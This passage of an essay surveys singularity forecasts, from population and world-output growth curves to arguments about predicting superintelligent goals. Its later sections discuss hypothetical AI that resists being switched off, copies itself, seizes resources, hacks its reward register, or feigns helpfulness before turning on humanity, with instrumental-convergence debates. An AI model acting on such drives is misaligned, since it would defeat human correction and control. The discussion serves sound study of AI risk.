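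*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a way to measure b. It plots the speed of improvement against the level already reached, both on logarithmic scales, and takes the slope over a moving window of time. The slope is 1 + b, so a slope reliably above 1 would be a warning, but only if physical limits, such as electric power and computer memory, were not about to constrain growth. This test is sensible for things with natural units, like people or dollars, but intelligence has no natural unit, and changing the scale changes the result. For example, if a score grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and nobody has shown which of the two is the right measure of intelligence.

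Theory doesn't settle the value of b either. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said he found it hard to justify knowledge growing in proportion to a power of itself greater than one. He preferred to multiply by a logarithm, arguing that the value of a network to each user rises only with the logarithm of its size. Growth proportional to x·(1 + log x) is double exponential and never reaches infinity in finite time, but the small change of squaring the logarithm produces a true singularity.

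Some economists have concluded that b must be exactly zero. A positive b implies infinite knowledge at some future date, and a negative b implies that knowledge began from nothing at some past date, and they find both absurd. As Sandberg points out, this assumes that the equation always holds. It could describe the economy well for centuries and then fail shortly before the predicted infinity, when something it leaves out becomes important. The infinity would then mark a change in the pattern of growth.

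### The doomsday formula

In the most famous of these forecasts, *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They began with the usual assumption that crowding slows the growth of animal populations because more animals compete for the same food. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until their numbers level off. But people can talk and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at growing food and surviving hazards. The growth rate would then rise with the number of people, which corresponds to a positive b in the equation above.

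They then collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In this formula, N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a b of about 1.01, and each doubling of the population takes roughly half of the time left before it becomes infinite. The formula typically differed from the data by about 7%, which is small for data covering two thousand years. The margin of error was under 1% for the exponent and 5.5 years either way for the date when the population becomes infinite, so the exact Friday was not meant seriously.

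Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The formula, run backwards, puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They did not expect an infinite number of people. Their paper was mostly an argument for birth control, and its subtitle made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before. The Science News headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) left out that condition.

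The formula gives about 2.8 billion people for 1960, 6.9 billion for 2000 and 27 billion for 2020. The actual figures were about 3.0, 6.1 and 7.8 billion, so the formula's result for 2020 was more than three times too high.

Accounts differ on when population stopped fitting the curve. Sandberg writes that it has not followed the curve since 1970, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, observes that it was still ahead of the curve in 1994. Both can be right, depending on whether the comparison uses the growth rate or the total. Under the formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.7% for 1968. The actual rate peaked that year at 2.1%, so population was pulling ahead of the curve. Then the actual rate began to fall, while the formula required it to rise to 3.7% by 2000 and 14% by 2020. Because of its earlier lead,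 total population stayed ahead of the curve until the mid-1990s.

This result is a problem for judging growth models by their fit. A demographer who checked the total in 1994 would have found that the formula matched it almost perfectly. The failure was visible only in the growth rate.

More people produced more ideas, which produced more food, which fed more people. This loop broke because people stopped having more children as they grew richer. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the break as the cancellation of a singularity that had been approaching for thousands of years. He adds that AI could restart the loop, because it might let people turn money into researchers without population growth. If so, the old curve would be evidence about what happens when the number of researchers grows with the economy, even though it failed as a forecast of population. It is also unclear whether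 new researchers would find ideas as easily as earlier ones did.

### Roodman's model of world output

World output stayed closer to its old curve than population did, because people in rich countries had fewer children but each produced more. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period, it grew from $1.6 billion a year (4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 each) to about $74 trillion. The early figures are rough guesses. A power law, the same kind of curve that von Foerster used, fits the whole series very well and reaches infinity in 2047.

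Roodman hoped that the infinity would disappear if he allowed for chance. History contains plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so he built a model in which growth tends to speed up with size but is also hit by random shocks. He simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, the economy took off by 3000 BCE, and in others it had still not done so by 5000 CE. The actual historical series stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

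The model still predicted that output would become infinite. Starting from the economy of 2019, it gave a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and a one in 10^69 chance that output would never explode. These figures assume that the model has the right structure and don't measure how likely that is, so the 16-year margin alone makes the date look far more certain than it is.

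Roodman's test of the model gives good reason to doubt its structure. He fitted it to the data before each date and checked how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the predicted range or above it, so the industrial revolution was a bigger break than the model allows. All four figures since 1990 were low relative to the model's predictions. To follow the fitted line, world output would have to reach $500 trillion in 2037, which requires average growth of about 11% a year from 2019. Growth averaged under 4% a year between 2000 and 2019.

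Others disagree about the shape of past growth. *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) plots one divided by world output, which turns hyperbolic growth into a straight line sloping down towards zero. The plot is straight for most of history, but from the early 1900s output grew more slowly than the hyperbola predicts. Hanson found that a few separate exponential eras fit the data better than a hyperbola. In Sandberg's summary, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers, and much faster again with industry. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next jump should come some time this century. This forecast also relies on past growth, but its date is much vaguer, and it predicts a new growth rate instead of infinite output.

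The slowdown does not necessarily count against the idea behind Roodman's model. Davidson notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though world output accelerated over the previous ten thousand. The change in family size can explain both. Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that in the plausible models ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth requires ever more researchers. Growth speeds up only if a richer world also produces more researchers, as it did until the late nineteenth century and might again with AI. On this account, the date of an explosion depends on when AI can replace researchers, which we can't learn from the ancient data.

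Roodman doesn't treat 2047 as a literal prediction either. In Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, he shows that the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources that the economy can use up, and that explosion can then turn into implosion. A revised version, Roodman (2026), still gives 2047 as the median year. He contrasts this with the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, and concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. That conclusion is much safer than the date because it holds even if the curve eventually bends down.

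### Looking for a singularity in the economic statistics

The economist William Nordhaus asked what an economy heading for a singularity would look like and whether the United States looked like that. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, final version published 2021), he counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

His answer depends on how easily information can replace everything else. A bakery can replace its cashier with a screen, but it still needs flour. If most of the economy consists of things like flour that computers can't supply, computers could become almost free without making much difference, because nearly all spending would go on those things. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is above one, an input that gets cheaper takes up a growing share of costs. Computers would then dominate production, and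 since computers also help to make computers, growth would have no limit.

In one simulation, Nordhaus held the number of workers constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth showed no dramatic change for decades, then soared after about seventy years. Owners of capital ended up with nearly all the income, but wages were growing by 200% a year in year eighty, because even a tiny share of such an enormous economy was a large amount.

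Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity to look for in the data, and two were weakly positive. The first was capital's share of income, which had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. In his simulation, growth took off when that share reached 80%, which at the current rate would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years. The second was the growing importance of information capital, such as software and computers, but it was growing too slowly to dominate within a century. He concluded that the singularity was "not near".

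The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates these tests. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's signs and added others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. As of 1 July 2026, two of its twelve indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral.

| Sign of a coming singularity | Nordhaus's result | July 2026 |
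|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Negative | Direction unclear |
| Information capital's share rises | Positive, over 100 years | Mild to strong evidence |
| Statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | No series yet |

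The two strong results are less impressive than they seem, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares each indicator with where it would be if its trend had gone flat in 2010. A trend that keeps rising can therefore score as strong evidence, and both of the strong indicators were continuing a long climb. Growth and productivity, where a singularity would eventually have to show up, showed no break, and the lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation".

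Nordhaus's tests are good at showing that a singularity had not begun, but much worse at showing when one would, so they are weak evidence that it is a century away. He extended slow trends in a straight line, but in a singularity trends stop being straight. In his own simulation, growth showed very little sign of a singularity in the first few decades. His tests could also detect a singularity where there was none, since he thought that housing and poor measurement might explain much of the rise in capital's share.

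A recent model weakens the first test. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines become more productive as firms accumulate data, and output becomes infinite in finite time even though extra data brings diminishing returns. Nordhaus had to assume that capital and labour were easy to substitute, but in this model they can start out as complements, because accumulating data eventually makes machines good enough to take over individual tasks. A low elasticity of substitution today would therefore not rule out a singularity.

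Investors' plans might be more informative than past output. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025, and from forecasts that they would spend about twice as much in 2026. The firms would risk bankruptcy unless profits grew to match. To justify the spending projected up to 2027, a boom would have to make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. That would be a very large boom, but still a single, finite jump. The investors might also be wrong.

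The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes Kurzweil's 2024 book, where he admits that measured productivity growth has slowed since the internet revolution of the 1990s and calls this a great economic mystery. By Nordhaus's figures, the price of a standard computation halved about every eleven months from 1940 to 2014, but no explosion in output followed. Kurzweil is right that better computers should help eventually, but a smooth curve for computing doesn't by itself give a date for anything else.

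### S-curves and the habit of watching what is about to peak

The physicist Theodore Modis objects that real growth processes follow S-curves at every scale, including the long curve Kurzweil builds from shorter ones. The standard S-curve comes from the equation dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling on x. While x is far below K, the last factor is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential.

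Suppose that one quantity grows exponentially from 1 at 3% a year, and another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After a century, they stand at about 20.1 and 19.7, and no historical data are precise enough to tell them apart. After 230 years, the first has reached nearly 1,000 and the second only about 500. The first then keeps growing exponentially, while the second levels off near its ceiling.

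Kurzweil speaks of a "knee" in the curve, where growth is about to shoot upwards. An exponential curve has no knee, because where it appears to bend depends on how one draws the axes. Modis argues that if the process is an S-curve, it will grow only about another hundredfold after reaching the apparent knee.

Modis and Kurzweil even drew opposite conclusions from the same data. According to Sandberg, Modis collected major turning points in the history of the universe and estimated how much complexity each had added. The best fit was an S-curve, with the present about halfway along it. Kurzweil replotted the turning points and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. Modis replied by criticizing Kurzweil's method and questioning whether the data were independent.

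I don't think either side can win this argument with turning points.

People remember recent events better than ancient ones and find them more dramatic, so the turning points in almost any list will seem to come faster towards the present. Theorists can also easily choose the points that suit their theory. One author calculated from just five "mindsteps" that such shifts would converge on 2053, and other researchers got a date of about 2080 from the timing of economic crises.

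Kurzweil has a stronger case with computing, where he can invite critics to name a machine from 1901 that beats one from 2001 on price. But his argument depends on a new technology arriving each time an old one levels off. He conceded that transport had reached the top of its S-curve, and explained that better communication had met most of the need for it. This may well be true, but one could explain almost any stalled curve in a similar way.

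Chislenko also observed in the 1998 exchange that people had watched population while it was exploding, then energy use, expansion into space, and computer memory and speed, moving on each time growth slowed. He thought this was natural, because the quantities that attract the most attention are those about to peak, and at the time all of history looks like preparation for their explosion. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

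Adams's coal curve and von Foerster's population curve both fit this pattern. An S-curve climbs fastest at its midpoint, so a trend that follows one starts to slow just when it is most exciting. This should make people more suspicious of whichever curve is in fashion, but it can't show that computing or AI is about to peak, because people sometimes watch a trend because it matters.

### What a date leaves out

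Even if one of these curves is right and world output shoots up in 2047, we couldn't tell from the curve whether people would own any of that output, or whether they would still exist. An economy of machines building more machines for their own purposes could produce the same figures as one that made everybody rich. We also couldn't tell whether the change would be permanent or a boom that would exhaust its resources and collapse.

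Kurzweil does describe life after 2045, but he needs premises besides the growth curves to do so. In his 2005 book, he accepted that it is hard to see past the singularity, and answered that physicists have learned a lot about the inside of black holes without visiting one. The comparison is partly fair, but physicists can do this because they have a theory that still applies inside the horizon. The law of accelerating returns is a theory of how much computing there will be, and it doesn't cover what anyone will do with it.

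His more important premise is that people will merge with their machines. He expected engineers to learn the methods of intelligence by studying the brain, and people to gradually add artificial parts to their own minds. The resulting intelligence would continue human civilisation and remain recognisably human, even where it was no longer biological. In the 2024 book, he accepted that people can't comprehend such a radical change with their present intelligence, but expected them to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as it happens.

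If that happens, Kurzweil can reasonably say that the people of 2050 will still care about health, knowledge and one another's company. But developers built the leading AI systems of the 2020s by training large neural networks on data, mostly without copying the brain or joining anyone's mind to a machine. Learning from human writing may make these systems somewhat human-like, but growth in computing doesn't guarantee that their successors will share human goals.

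## The view that goals can be predicted when methods cannot

Kurzweil could describe life after 2045 only by assuming that future minds would still care about human things. Yudkowsky and Bostrom think forecasters should start by asking what the machines will want. They agree with Vinge that nobody can predict a greater mind's actions step by step, but they think people who know its goals, and know that it is very capable, can often predict the result.

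### Predicting the win without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that a weak chess player who believes Garry Kasparov is the better player holds a belief about how the game will end. They expect the final position to be one of the many in which Kasparov has won. This belief doesn't let them predict his next move, because they can only guess the best move they can see, and they would guess the same move for an ordinary grandmaster.

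His example is a lift to the airport. A visitor to a strange city gets into a friend's car and has no idea at each junction whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on. Yet the visitor is confident of arriving, and would be just as confident if the journey had started elsewhere in the city. To predict this, the visitor must know that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

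Chess ratings put numbers on this kind of confidence. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is d points above an opponent's has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. If the players have equal ratings, d is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. With a 400-point edge, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. With an 800-point edge it is 1/1.01, or 0.99. A player who is 800 points behind should expect to take about one point from a hundred games, and can work this out beforehand without being able to name the opponent's next move in any of them.

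The formula's only input is the difference between two players' ratings, which come from past chess results. This limits its use for predictions about a superintelligence, which will have no record of contests against humanity when it first appears. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, also warns against reading too much into such scores. If someone's chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% to 88%, their rating rises by the same amount each time, but their mathematical ability does not.

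A spectator's forecast of a chess game's result can contain information that their forecasts of the individual moves do not. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page from a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, illustrates this with an example. Suppose that a spectator assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, might make. A spectator who knows nothing about chess might assign 5% to each of twenty legal moves. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using exactly those probabilities. The spectator's expectations about the next move are the same for both programs, but the spectator should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly.

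If Deep Blue makes a move that its opponent thought very unlikely, the move is probably good, and the opponent should expect to lose sooner. An equally surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The spectator can tell the two cases apart only by knowing how each program chooses its moves, and the list of probabilities doesn't include that information.

Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the state of mind in which people become less sure of a program's actions and more sure of the outcome as the program gets smarter. Engineers who want a superhuman chess program have to accept this uncertainty. *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises* summarises Yudkowsky's essay on the subject as describing "a weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes.

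The view that goals can be predicted when methods cannot does not apply to very simple games. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not surprise a good player with a better move.

### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom applied similar reasoning to the whole future in the 1998 exchange about Vinge's concept. He argued that people would either create the first superintelligences or become them, so they should be able to influence what those minds valued. The superintelligences would then have the technology to make the world fit their values. Predicting the world after the singularity might therefore only require working out which values the most influential people would hold when the first superintelligence arrived.

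Bostrom thought there might be fairly few plausible candidates for a superintelligence's goals. Each would define an "attractor", a state of the world containing as much as possible of whatever the superintelligence valued. Matter in the region it had colonised would gradually, or perhaps very quickly, take on that arrangement. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because once history was on one of these tracks it would follow it to the end. If the hypothesis is true, a forecaster doesn't need to understand the inventions made along the way.

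This view relies on the builders giving the superintelligence the values they intend. In 1998, Bostrom thought that it would get other values only if someone made a serious mistake. He found a superintelligence that wanted to turn all matter into park benches implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anybody would build such a machine.

Bostrom had become less comfortable with this view by the time he wrote his best-known paper on the subject, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued there that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating digits of pi forever, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. The paper's "orthogonality thesis" holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. If so, the list of goals an AI might have is short only if its builders are competent.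 Less competent builders could produce an AI with a goal involving sand, park benches or any number of other things that nobody would choose.

### Three routes to a forecast

Bostrom still thought that people could predict something about such minds, and he described three ways to do it.

The first route is design competence. If programmers can give a superintelligence a stable goal, it will pursue that goal, and the smarter it is, the more resourcefully it will do so. To use this route, a forecaster must know who will build the system, what they will want from it and, hardest by far, whether they have the skill to succeed. A forecaster who knows all this can predict the system's goal before the system exists.

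The second way to predict a superintelligence's goals is through inheritance. If engineers scanned a human brain in fine detail and ran it as software, the copy might have the original person's motives, and might keep some of them even after engineers made it superintelligent. A forecaster would need to know the person and how faithful the copy was. Bostrom warned that the process could easily corrupt the person's values, either during the scan or during later enhancement. Systems that learn from human writing are at best a partial case, because there is no particular person whose motives they would inherit.

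The third route, convergent instrumental reasons, requires the least knowledge of goals. An agent pursues an instrumental goal for the sake of something else, as most people pursue money. If some means are useful for almost any end, a forecaster can expect a superintelligence to pursue them whatever its final goal is. The forecaster only has to know that the superintelligence has some goal and can see what would serve it. Bostrom thought this method would work better for smarter agents, because they are more likely to notice what is in their interest.

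Arbital illustrates the same idea with a giant alien machine. Explorers who found superconducting cables in it could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the aliens wanted the power for.

### The chess robot that won't be switched off

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, was the first to work out such a list in detail. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference summary, gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess.

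- The robot will want to improve itself, because a better algorithm helps in every later game.
- It will want to be rational. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy and never ending up anywhere better.
- It will want to keep its goal, because a future version that had lost interest in chess would play less of it.
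- It will protect itself, because a robot that is switched off plays no chess at all.
- It will want space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, and it will have no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

Omohundro concluded that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal. He thought that trying to block self-improvement was hopeless, because an intelligent system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argued that if a system's goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing no chess, then it should try to avoid being turned off.

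The same talk shows how much a forecast can depend on a detail. Suppose the robot records its wins in an internal register. If its designers told it to maximize that number, it can ignore chess and increase the number directly. That wouldn't work if they had told it to win actual games. In either case the designers would say they had built a robot to win at chess, so a forecaster who knew only that would be wrong about one of the two robots.

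Bostrom called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. His own list of instrumental goals is survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, which people can lack even when they have good reason to do something, such as file a tax return.

Bostrom also gave exceptions to nearly every item. A program that can copy itself might have no reason to preserve any one copy, as long as something with its goals survives. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. Some agents also don't need more intelligence. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

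Even a superintelligence with a modest goal might keep gathering resources. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them in a moment, but it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly. It might then gather more resources to check again, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. Bostrom thought that an extremely wide range of goals would lead a superintelligence without serious rivals to expand through space in roughly a sphere, at some fraction of the speed of light.

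This is a lot to predict about a mind whose goals are unknown. But Bostrom stressed that it does not make the mind's behaviour easy to predict, since the mind might pursue these things in ways we would never think of, perhaps using undiscovered physics. A blog post on the thesis from the IEET, a technology think tank, concludes only that convergence makes superintelligent AI "slightly more predictable".

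### Where the chess comparison breaks down

In chess, the goal and the rules never change, and everybody knows what counts as winning. Any surprises are also limited to moves on the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, noted that a novice can't imagine every move a strong program might make, but does know that it won't knock the board over.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, turns this into an objection to Omohundro. It argues that a chess program searches through possible positions, and its goal has no meaning outside them. More computing power would let it search more positions, but no position contains an off switch, so the program could never start defending one. The argument is right about ordinary chess programs, but it doesn't apply to Omohundro's robot, which plans its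 actions in a world where off switches exist. It also gives little reassurance about AI agents that people use to write software and run errands online.

The other differences from chess are more damaging. A passenger who doesn't know what the driver wants can't predict where the car will go, however good the driver is. If the driver may change their mind halfway, the passenger can at best predict the first half of the trip. And a driver who wants to reach the airport, save petrol and visit an aunt on the way might take any of several routes, depending on how much each goal matters to them.

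If everything an agent has done so far has led to the same sort of result, a forecaster can guess that the result is its goal and expect more of it. But many different goals could have produced the same behaviour. Suppose a superintelligence wants only to calculate digits of pi, and for now the best way to get more computers is to be useful to people. It will be useful for years, and an observer will reasonably conclude that it wants to help. Bostrom pointed out that if it ever found it could calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once.

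The argument is also much weaker when there are several superintelligences. Elo gives a confident forecast only when one player is far better than the other. Between equals it gives 0.5, the same as a guess made without knowing either player. Evenly matched agents with conflicting goals may produce an outcome that none of them wanted, just as two drivers fighting over the wheel may end up in a ditch. Bostrom admitted that rivalry complicates the convergent reasons in ways that nobody fully understands. For example, an agent that arrives late may find that others have already taken everything worth having. Economic theory may help predict how competing agents behave, but it would forecast prices and incentives instead of a single agent's aims.

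Even if one superintelligence wins and everyone knows its exact goal, people could still know very little about the resulting world. Bostrom raised this problem himself in 1998, using the example of a universe that maximises pleasure. It might be very hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure, which could be a trillion blissful animals, one enormous brain, or something that doesn't look alive. Even if people knew the answer, they might be unable to imagine what it felt like to be there. He thought that posthumans could be as incomprehensible as Vinge feared in this respect, while many aspects of their behaviour remained predictable.

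### Do the means really converge?

The third route would be the most valuable because it would allow a forecast even when the goals are unknown. But several philosophers have recently concluded that it is weaker than Omohundro and Bostrom suggested.

One problem is that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he isn't going to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether a superintelligence will gather resources likewise depends on the drawbacks, the risks and what else it could be doing. A drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so replying that nothing has much of a drawback for a superintelligence already assumes something about its desires.

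Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and represents her desires with a function that gives each possible world a number, which is higher the more she likes that world. He draws the numbers at random, independently of one another. Each has the same average and is as likely to fall above it as below. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected value, as she judges it.

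Given any two options, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one involves seizing all the world's computers. But three biases appear in more complicated decisions.

The first bias is towards options that leave less to chance. If an option leads to one world for certain, its expected value is a single random number. If it might lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, its expected value is the average of four random numbers, which varies less. When the numbers follow a bell curve, the spread is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 for the certain option and 0.5 for the other. The certain option is therefore more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three options, the chances that Sia picks each are about 38%,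 33% and 29%.

The second bias is towards Sia keeping her desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and will certainly take the first if she changes her desires now. Changing them leads to one possible world, while keeping them lets her pick the better of two. Each of the three worlds is equally likely to be her favourite, so she has a two in three chance of keeping her desires.

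The third bias, towards options that allow more choices later, works the same way. If Sia must get one of ten prizes, and can either take the first today or wait and choose among the other nine, she will wait nine times out of ten.

Gallow shows that this last result, though it resembles a desire for power or survival, can favour the opposite. In one example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she gets the same choice again if she survives. Because the further choices all come after the roulette, random desires make her more likely to play. He found no general bias towards survival, cleverness, technology or resources, and judged the thesis "mostly false".

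A defender can reply that Gallow's random desires are very odd. He draws the value an agent gives each world separately, so an agent that adores a world with a million paperclips is no more likely than any other agent to like a world with a million and one. Almost any goal that a person could describe in a sentence has more pattern than this. If Sia wants more of something, whether paperclips, theorems or happy children, extra energy and matter will usually help. Gallow's simple decisions also contain little that resembles building a power station, which is useful because the power can later be used for many things.

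This seems a good reply, but it relies on a claim about what the goals of AI systems will be like, and the third route was attractive because it needed almost no such claim.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar position. He finds at least some truth in the idea that power serves most goals, but thinks it may not predict much, because one can't always tell which of two options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, control of a bank might be worth more than control of a laboratory to one agent and much less to another. Tarsney adds that the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Similarly, the winner of a chess game can be predicted most confidently when one side is overwhelmingly stronger.

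Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He argues that the case for expecting AI to disempower humanity needs a strong version of the thesis, and that none of the leading defences, including the mathematical results known as the "power-seeking theorems", establishes one.

Researchers still use the thesis. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about how AI agents might treat human override as a cost, builds on instrumental convergence as its central result. It also reports Gallow's objection that random desires produce only biases, not guarantees.

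If an AI system had even a modest tendency to resist changes to its goals, its owners would want to know before giving it control of anything important. But a modest tendency can't support a confident forecast of the world in fifty years.

### Why optimists and pessimists both rely on it

Yudkowsky has used this style of argument to support both hopeful and catastrophic forecasts. *Belief in Intelligence* ends with his hopes for "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", a kind of mind about which he wanted especially precise abstract knowledge. If its goals were good, people could trust the outcome as the passenger trusts the driver. By 2023, in a passage that Gallow quotes, he thought that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Both forecasts assume that the machine will achieve its goals, but they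 differ about what those goals will be.

This is why pessimists don't think they need to explain exactly how an AI would defeat humanity. A beginner can't explain how a grandmaster will win either, but will still lose. Optimists can likewise expect a superintelligence that wants to cure cancer to find a cure, even if nobody knows the method yet. Both arguments are fair, but they assume that the AI is pursuing the goal in question. Elo ratings have the same limit, since they predict the expected score if two people play a game but not whether they will play.

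The optimist still has to show that designers can choose a superintelligence's goals and make them last. The pessimist does not need to know which goal the machine will have if nearly all goals lead to seizing resources. But that argument requires the strong form of instrumental convergence, which the recent criticism has left in doubt. Without it, the pessimist also needs to know what goals AI systems are likely to have, and Gallow thinks only careful empirical work can answer that.

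## The view that foresight fades gradually

Hanson rejected Vinge's wall without relying on a theory of what machines would want. He expected the world after the first superhuman minds to be hard to predict for ordinary reasons, with some features foreseeable long in advance and others unknown until they arrive. In the 1998 exchange, he wrote that "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

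Forecasts can become less precise gradually, with no date after which nothing can be predicted. Suppose a demographer knows only that a city will grow by between 1% and 2% a year. The highest forecast is about 10% above the lowest after ten years, 64% above it after fifty, and 2.7 times as large after a hundred. The ten-year forecast is good enough for planning a school, and the hundred-year one might still help someone decide whether to protect a reservoir.

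### Goldfish and butterflies

Vinge thought people might understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand people. Hanson objected that this puts all minds on a single scale, where no creature can understand one much higher up. He argued that the important step came when the ancestors of modern humans acquired general language. Theories of language, logic and computation all draw a sharp line between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. A goldfish is on the restricted side and understands nothing abstract about people or anything else. People are on the general side, and so are some computer programs that Hanson called "really stupid" but thought could understand almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail.

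If this view is right, someone could explain a much greater mind to us in outline. Hanson accepted that the best account of such a mind might need concepts nobody had developed yet. But he saw little reason to think people couldn't develop them, and pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in a few years of serious work.

Damien Sullivan, another commentator, supported this view by comparing machines. A computer with a large memory can do more than one with a small memory, but only because it has more space to work with. A computer and a wristwatch differ in kind, because no amount of extra memory would let the watch run a program. Many people can follow any set of instructions step by step, as a computer does, so Sullivan grouped them with the computers. He thought belief in a second difference in kind, somewhere above the human level, was purely a matter of faith.

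However, an explanation that is possible in principle can still be too long for anyone to follow. Someone who followed one step a second would need about 32,000 years to get through a trillion-step argument. Hanson answered that groups of people already understand and manage systems that no single member could. This helps if the argument can be divided into parts that different people can check, as the design of an aircraft can.

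A more serious problem is that an explanation needs someone who already has the concepts. A visitor from the future could perhaps have taught quantum mechanics to a medieval scholar, but without the visitor, the scholar couldn't have used it to forecast the transistor. Hanson's argument is therefore a better reason to think that people could come to understand a posthuman world once they were in it than to think that they can describe it beforehand.

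Hal Finney, a member of the Extropians list, questioned the common claim that we will understand posthumans no better than an insect understands us. Insects probably don't understand anything, he said, so he asked instead whether the rough model of the world contained in their instincts works on humans. He thought it worked reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom do want to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without knowing anything about human society. People might likewise predict the few aspects of posthuman behaviour that matter most to them.

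But Finney's examples are mostly insects that have done well. A butterfly's instincts may protect it from a child with a net, but they don't prepare it for a farmer who plans to plough up the meadow next spring. The insect's model covers human behaviour that resembles what other large animals do, but not the things only humans do, which include some of the greatest dangers to it.

### Futures that no mind could bring about

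Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and held that an event is predictable to some extent whenever we have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it would have been foolish to call the result unpredictable. By this standard, a forecaster who can rule out even one possible future knows something about the world after the threshold.

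Physics rules out quite a few future technologies. According to special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into their own past, and physicists have strong reasons to think neither is possible. Quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies an unknown quantum state. Two groups proved this in 1982 using facts known since the 1920s, so people can discover new limits on all future technology without any new physics.

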